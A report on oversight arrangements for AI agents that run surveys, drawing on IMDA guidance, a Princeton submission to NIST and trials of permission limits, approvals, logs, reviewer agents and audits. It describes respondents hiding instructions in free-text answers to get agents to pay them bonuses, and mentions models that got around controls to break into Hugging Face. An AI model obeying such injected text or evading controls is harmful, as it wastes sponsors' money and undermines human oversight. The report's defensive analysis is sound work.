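IMDA collected these practices from companies and did not test whether they reduce errors. Several of the companies sell the systems they describe, so the case studies are better evidence that an arrangement is workable than that it is effective.

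In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on agent security, naming three dangers: outside attacks, deliberately planted weaknesses, and harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with. Princeton University's submission of March 2026 concentrates on the third. It argues that an agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical cases is a security problem even without an attacker.

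The submission recommends that NIST standardise tests in which agents repeat each task under varied conditions, and that organisations set minimum reliability scores for each kind of use. Organisations should also retest agents regularly, because an update can make a model more accurate but less consistent. Retesting would be expensive for surveys, because an expert would need 84 hours, at six hours each, to check the 14 straight successes needed for confidence in an 80% success rate. Unlike a library, a panel company or software vendor could spread that cost over many customers.

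The Princeton researchers also want a reporting system like aviation's, where staff can describe incidents anonymously and others can learn from them. Through such a system, hundreds of survey teams could learn that a template they share had lost its consent page. All of this is non-binding advice to NIST.

### Where each check fits in a survey

IMDA, the Princeton team and researchers who have run trials propose or use checks that each catch a different kind of failure.

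| Arrangement | Steps of the survey | A failure it could catch | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions and budgets | Set before step 1, enforced throughout | Paying $15 instead of $1.50 | A misleading question |
| Preregistered plan | Written by step 5, checked at steps 10 to 12 | Changing the analysis to get a striking result | A poor plan carried out faithfully |
| Approval at consequential steps | Steps 8 to 10 | Launching to the wrong group | An error the approver overlooks |
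| Activity log | Throughout | An unauthorised export of names | Anything nobody looks for |
| Agent identifier | Steps 6 to 10 | A study that no one admits launching | Bad work by a registered agent |
| Reviewer agent | Steps 2 to 4, 11 and 12 | Sample sizes that differ between sections | A mistake both agents make |
| Random audit | After step 12 | A fault that many studies share | Harm to people who have already answered |

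### Limits and plans made before the launch

Limits on what an agent can do work even when nobody is monitoring it. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing those limits in software rather than in the agent's instructions, which the agent may lose track of or an attacker may get around. For a survey, the agent's account could be allowed to create drafts but not publish them, and to read answers but not respondents' names.

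Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses such limits for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a set of employee records and a maximum total payment. The agent never sees names or bank details, and separate hardware blocks any action outside the authorisation.

A survey could use the same design. If 500 people are to receive $1.50 each, an $800 ceiling on total payments would stop an agent that typed $15 instead, which would have cost $7,500. The ceiling wouldn't stop an agent that paid 15 cents, so the reward per person should also be fixed. The main drawbacks are the time it takes to set the limits and the delay when they block something legitimate.

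Limiting an agent's permissions also protects against respondents who try to manipulate it. A respondent could hide an instruction in a free-text answer, such as telling the agent to pay them a bonus, and agents sometimes follow instructions they find in what they read. An agent that reads these answers should therefore not be able to send money or see other respondents' details. No trial has measured how often such limits prevent harm in surveys, but there is strong reason to expect them to work because they don't depend on the agent or a supervisor noticing a problem.

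A preregistered plan limits the analysis. The researcher records the main question, sample size, rules for excluding answers and planned analysis in a dated public registry before any data arrive. Afterwards, someone compares the report with the plan. Preregistration matters more with agents because they can try many analyses in minutes. If an agent runs 20 independent tests for differences that do not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95^20).

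Comparing the third manuscript in Explore Science's trial with a registered plan would quickly have exposed its undersized sample and unclear rule for excluding data. The plan has to be specific, because almost any analysis would fit a plan only to "explore attitudes to Sunday opening". A person should approve the plan, and the agent should report any extra analysis separately.

### Approval of the launch, payments and messages

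IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as making payments and sending communications. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database the agent doesn't normally use. In a survey, a person would approve the launch, any change in payment, any rejection of a submission and any message that departs from an agreed text. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions appear irreversible, which suggests that such a rule would rarely interrupt an agent, although the share may be higher in work with respondents.

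IMDA advises keeping approval requests short, stating the risk and letting the person edit a complicated proposal instead of only accepting or rejecting it. A request to launch a survey could show the questionnaire as respondents will see it, the number of respondents, the total cost and any changes since the last version.

Approval should also expire. In Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can last for the whole project. Lasting permission would be a mistake for a survey launch, because the agent could change the questionnaire after someone had read it. The scaffold can prevent this by tying approval to one version of the questionnaire. IMDA also recommends that systems refuse an action by default when the supervisor is unreachable, so a study submitted on Saturday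 might have to wait until Monday.

The evidence for human approval is mixed. Approval ensures that nothing launches unattended, but the person may still miss a bad question, as most programmers missed silent defects. Approval therefore works best after limits and automatic checks have removed the errors that software can find.

### Logs and identifiers

An activity log records the agent's plans, tool calls and results. With a good log, a researcher can see which respondents saw a faulty question and remove only their answers instead of discarding the whole survey. But a log also needs alerts, as OpenAI's Medicare incident showed. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as repeated failed commands or attempts to open forbidden data.

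The log should record the agent's actions as well as its explanations, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Logs that include respondents' answers also create a privacy risk, since they become a second store of personal data that the library has to protect and eventually delete.

An identifier links each agent to a responsible person or department. IMDA recommends a unique identity that others can verify, a central register of all agents, and a record of whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. It also suggests that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have. With these identifiers and records, a panel company could trace a complaint to the right researcher, suspend one faulty agent without closing the whole account, and count how many studies come from agents.

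Identifiers would be easy to add to a single survey but harder to introduce across the industry. IMDA acknowledges that most login systems assume one person per account and don't work well for an agent that serves several people or starts other agents. An identifier also helps only if the agent uses its assigned account. The models that broke into Hugging Face had already got around other controls, so a register alone would not have made them easy to trace.

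### Reviewer agents and random audits

A reviewer agent can check another agent's work at very little cost. Cyber Sierra, a company in Singapore, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires for businesses. A second model checks whether each answer addresses the question and is supported by the company's documents, while software calculates separate scores. If an answer still fails after three attempts, the system stops. Cyber Sierra says a job that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes. However, IMDA's account gives no error rate before or after the reviewer was added.

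The best evidence from surveys is Explore Science's trial, where removing reviewers led to failed and incomplete manuscripts, but reviewers often missed basic misconceptions. Using a reviewer from a different company may help, but perhaps less than hoped, because the Princeton team found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar reliability scores. Similar scores do not prove that the models fail on the same tasks. A research company could test this by giving several models the same faulty questionnaires.

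In a random audit, a person examines a few finished studies in depth, including some that looked safe. Dayos does this every two weeks for the requests its agent handles alone. IMDA recommends also auditing the human approvers, by measuring how long they take and how often they overrule the agent. Approvers who very rarely overrule it may be approving everything without reading it.

That rate is hard to interpret by itself. A supervisor would overrule the agent in 2% of requests if the agent were wrong in 2% and the supervisor caught every error, but also if the agent were wrong in 10% and the supervisor caught a fifth of the errors. An audit that counts the errors the supervisor missed can distinguish these cases. It takes expert time, but it is the only arrangement in the table that measures whether the others work.

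### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They collected claims about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and asked how the benefits and risks change as people give up control. Some risks exist at every level of autonomy because language models make mistakes. More autonomy makes these risks worse, since an error in one step can spread to later ones. Other effects are mixed. For example, a more autonomous agent offers more help but also encourages people to rely on it too much.

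They worry most about safety. Someone who hijacks an agent could steal confidential information, use it to damage the user's reputation or finances, and then find more victims. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. Their method shows which risks should grow with autonomy, but not how fast those risks grow or how likely serious harm is in a particular kind of work.

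"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" defines such agents as capable of "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". A survey agent with a fixed budget and restricted access would not meet this definition, even if nobody approved its launch, so the paper's conclusion would not apply to it. The paper's table of autonomy levels omits the words about constraints, which makes its position seem broader. Its general argument about ceding control still counts against the strong form of the forecast, while the middle form is close to what the paper recommends.

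IMDA, by contrast, holds that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale and that supervision should depend on the risk. The Princeton researchers also want the required reliability to rise with the agent's autonomy and the possible harm. Neither argues for removing people from important decisions. In their submission, the Princeton researchers also call collaboration between people and agents "woefully under-theorized and under-measured", which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a human approver makes an unreliable agent safe.

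Requiring approval for every action can remove most of the benefit of using an agent. If an agent makes 200 requests in a study and waits an average of ten minutes for each reply, it waits 33 hours in total, compared with three hours if it makes three requests and waits an hour for each. The Stanford studies collected their data in under an hour, so even a few slow approvals could take longer than the survey, though the delay would hardly matter to a library that surveys its residents once a year.

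This disagreement depends largely on whether people can list the dangerous actions in advance. For a routine survey they mostly can: launching the survey, paying participants, rejecting their responses, messaging them and exporting their personal data. The case for risk-based supervision is therefore stronger for routine surveys, provided the agent works through a few defined tools. An agent with an ordinary web browser can do almost anything a person can do online, so a complete list is impossible. The case for caution is also stronger for surveys about abuse or illness, where an apparently harmless follow-up question can cause distress.

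### Peer review and researchers' skills

Supervising each study well would not solve the problems caused by having far more studies. Prystawski and colleagues worry that automated science could flood journals with papers that people have to review. Explore Science's system took about 17 hours per manuscript, so one copy running all year could produce about 515. At $114 each, they would cost about $59,000, not counting the cost of participants. If three reviewers each spent five hours on every manuscript, the reviews would take about 7,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for four people.

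This is an upper limit on what one system could produce, not a prediction. Major publishers do not accept fully autonomous work, and most commercial and public-service surveys never go to a journal. Journals could also limit submissions per researcher, require a registered plan, or use AI to reject papers with obvious faults. But a submission limit would be hard to enforce if people submitted agents' work under their own names, and AI screening could miss the same errors that the agents missed when writing the papers.

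Science could also become less varied. Prystawski and colleagues warn that if many teams use the same agents, those teams may consider only the theories the agents tend to propose. Surveys could similarly become more alike, with every library asking residents about opening hours and none asking whether they feel welcome. Writing the first draft without the agent, as Wu and colleagues advise, would reduce this risk too.

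Prystawski and colleagues also expect automation to take away work that young scientists learn from, leaving fewer people able to judge what the agents produce. That would weaken supervision. If survey reviewers performed like the programmers in the earlier experiment, a company whose experts retired and left only beginners to review would let through 83 of every 100 silent errors instead of 43.

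They reply that researchers should use these systems as tools, not replacements, for example to compare theories before paying for more expensive experiments. They point out that software has repeatedly let scientists work at a higher level without handling every detail. Few researchers now calculate regressions by hand, and their work has not suffered as a result.

An agent is only partly comparable to a statistics program. The program always gives the same answer for the same data and commands, so researchers can trust it without repeating the arithmetic. An agent may choose a different analysis on each run, and its user needs enough skill to recognise a bad choice. The reply also doesn't address the number of papers, which a useful tool may increase.

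IMDA advises organisations to train staff to oversee agents while maintaining the basic skills of their profession. A company that runs 100 studies a month could have trainees do two of them without an agent. At 40 hours each, these would take 80 hours a month. The company could also use them to compare the agents' work with people's.
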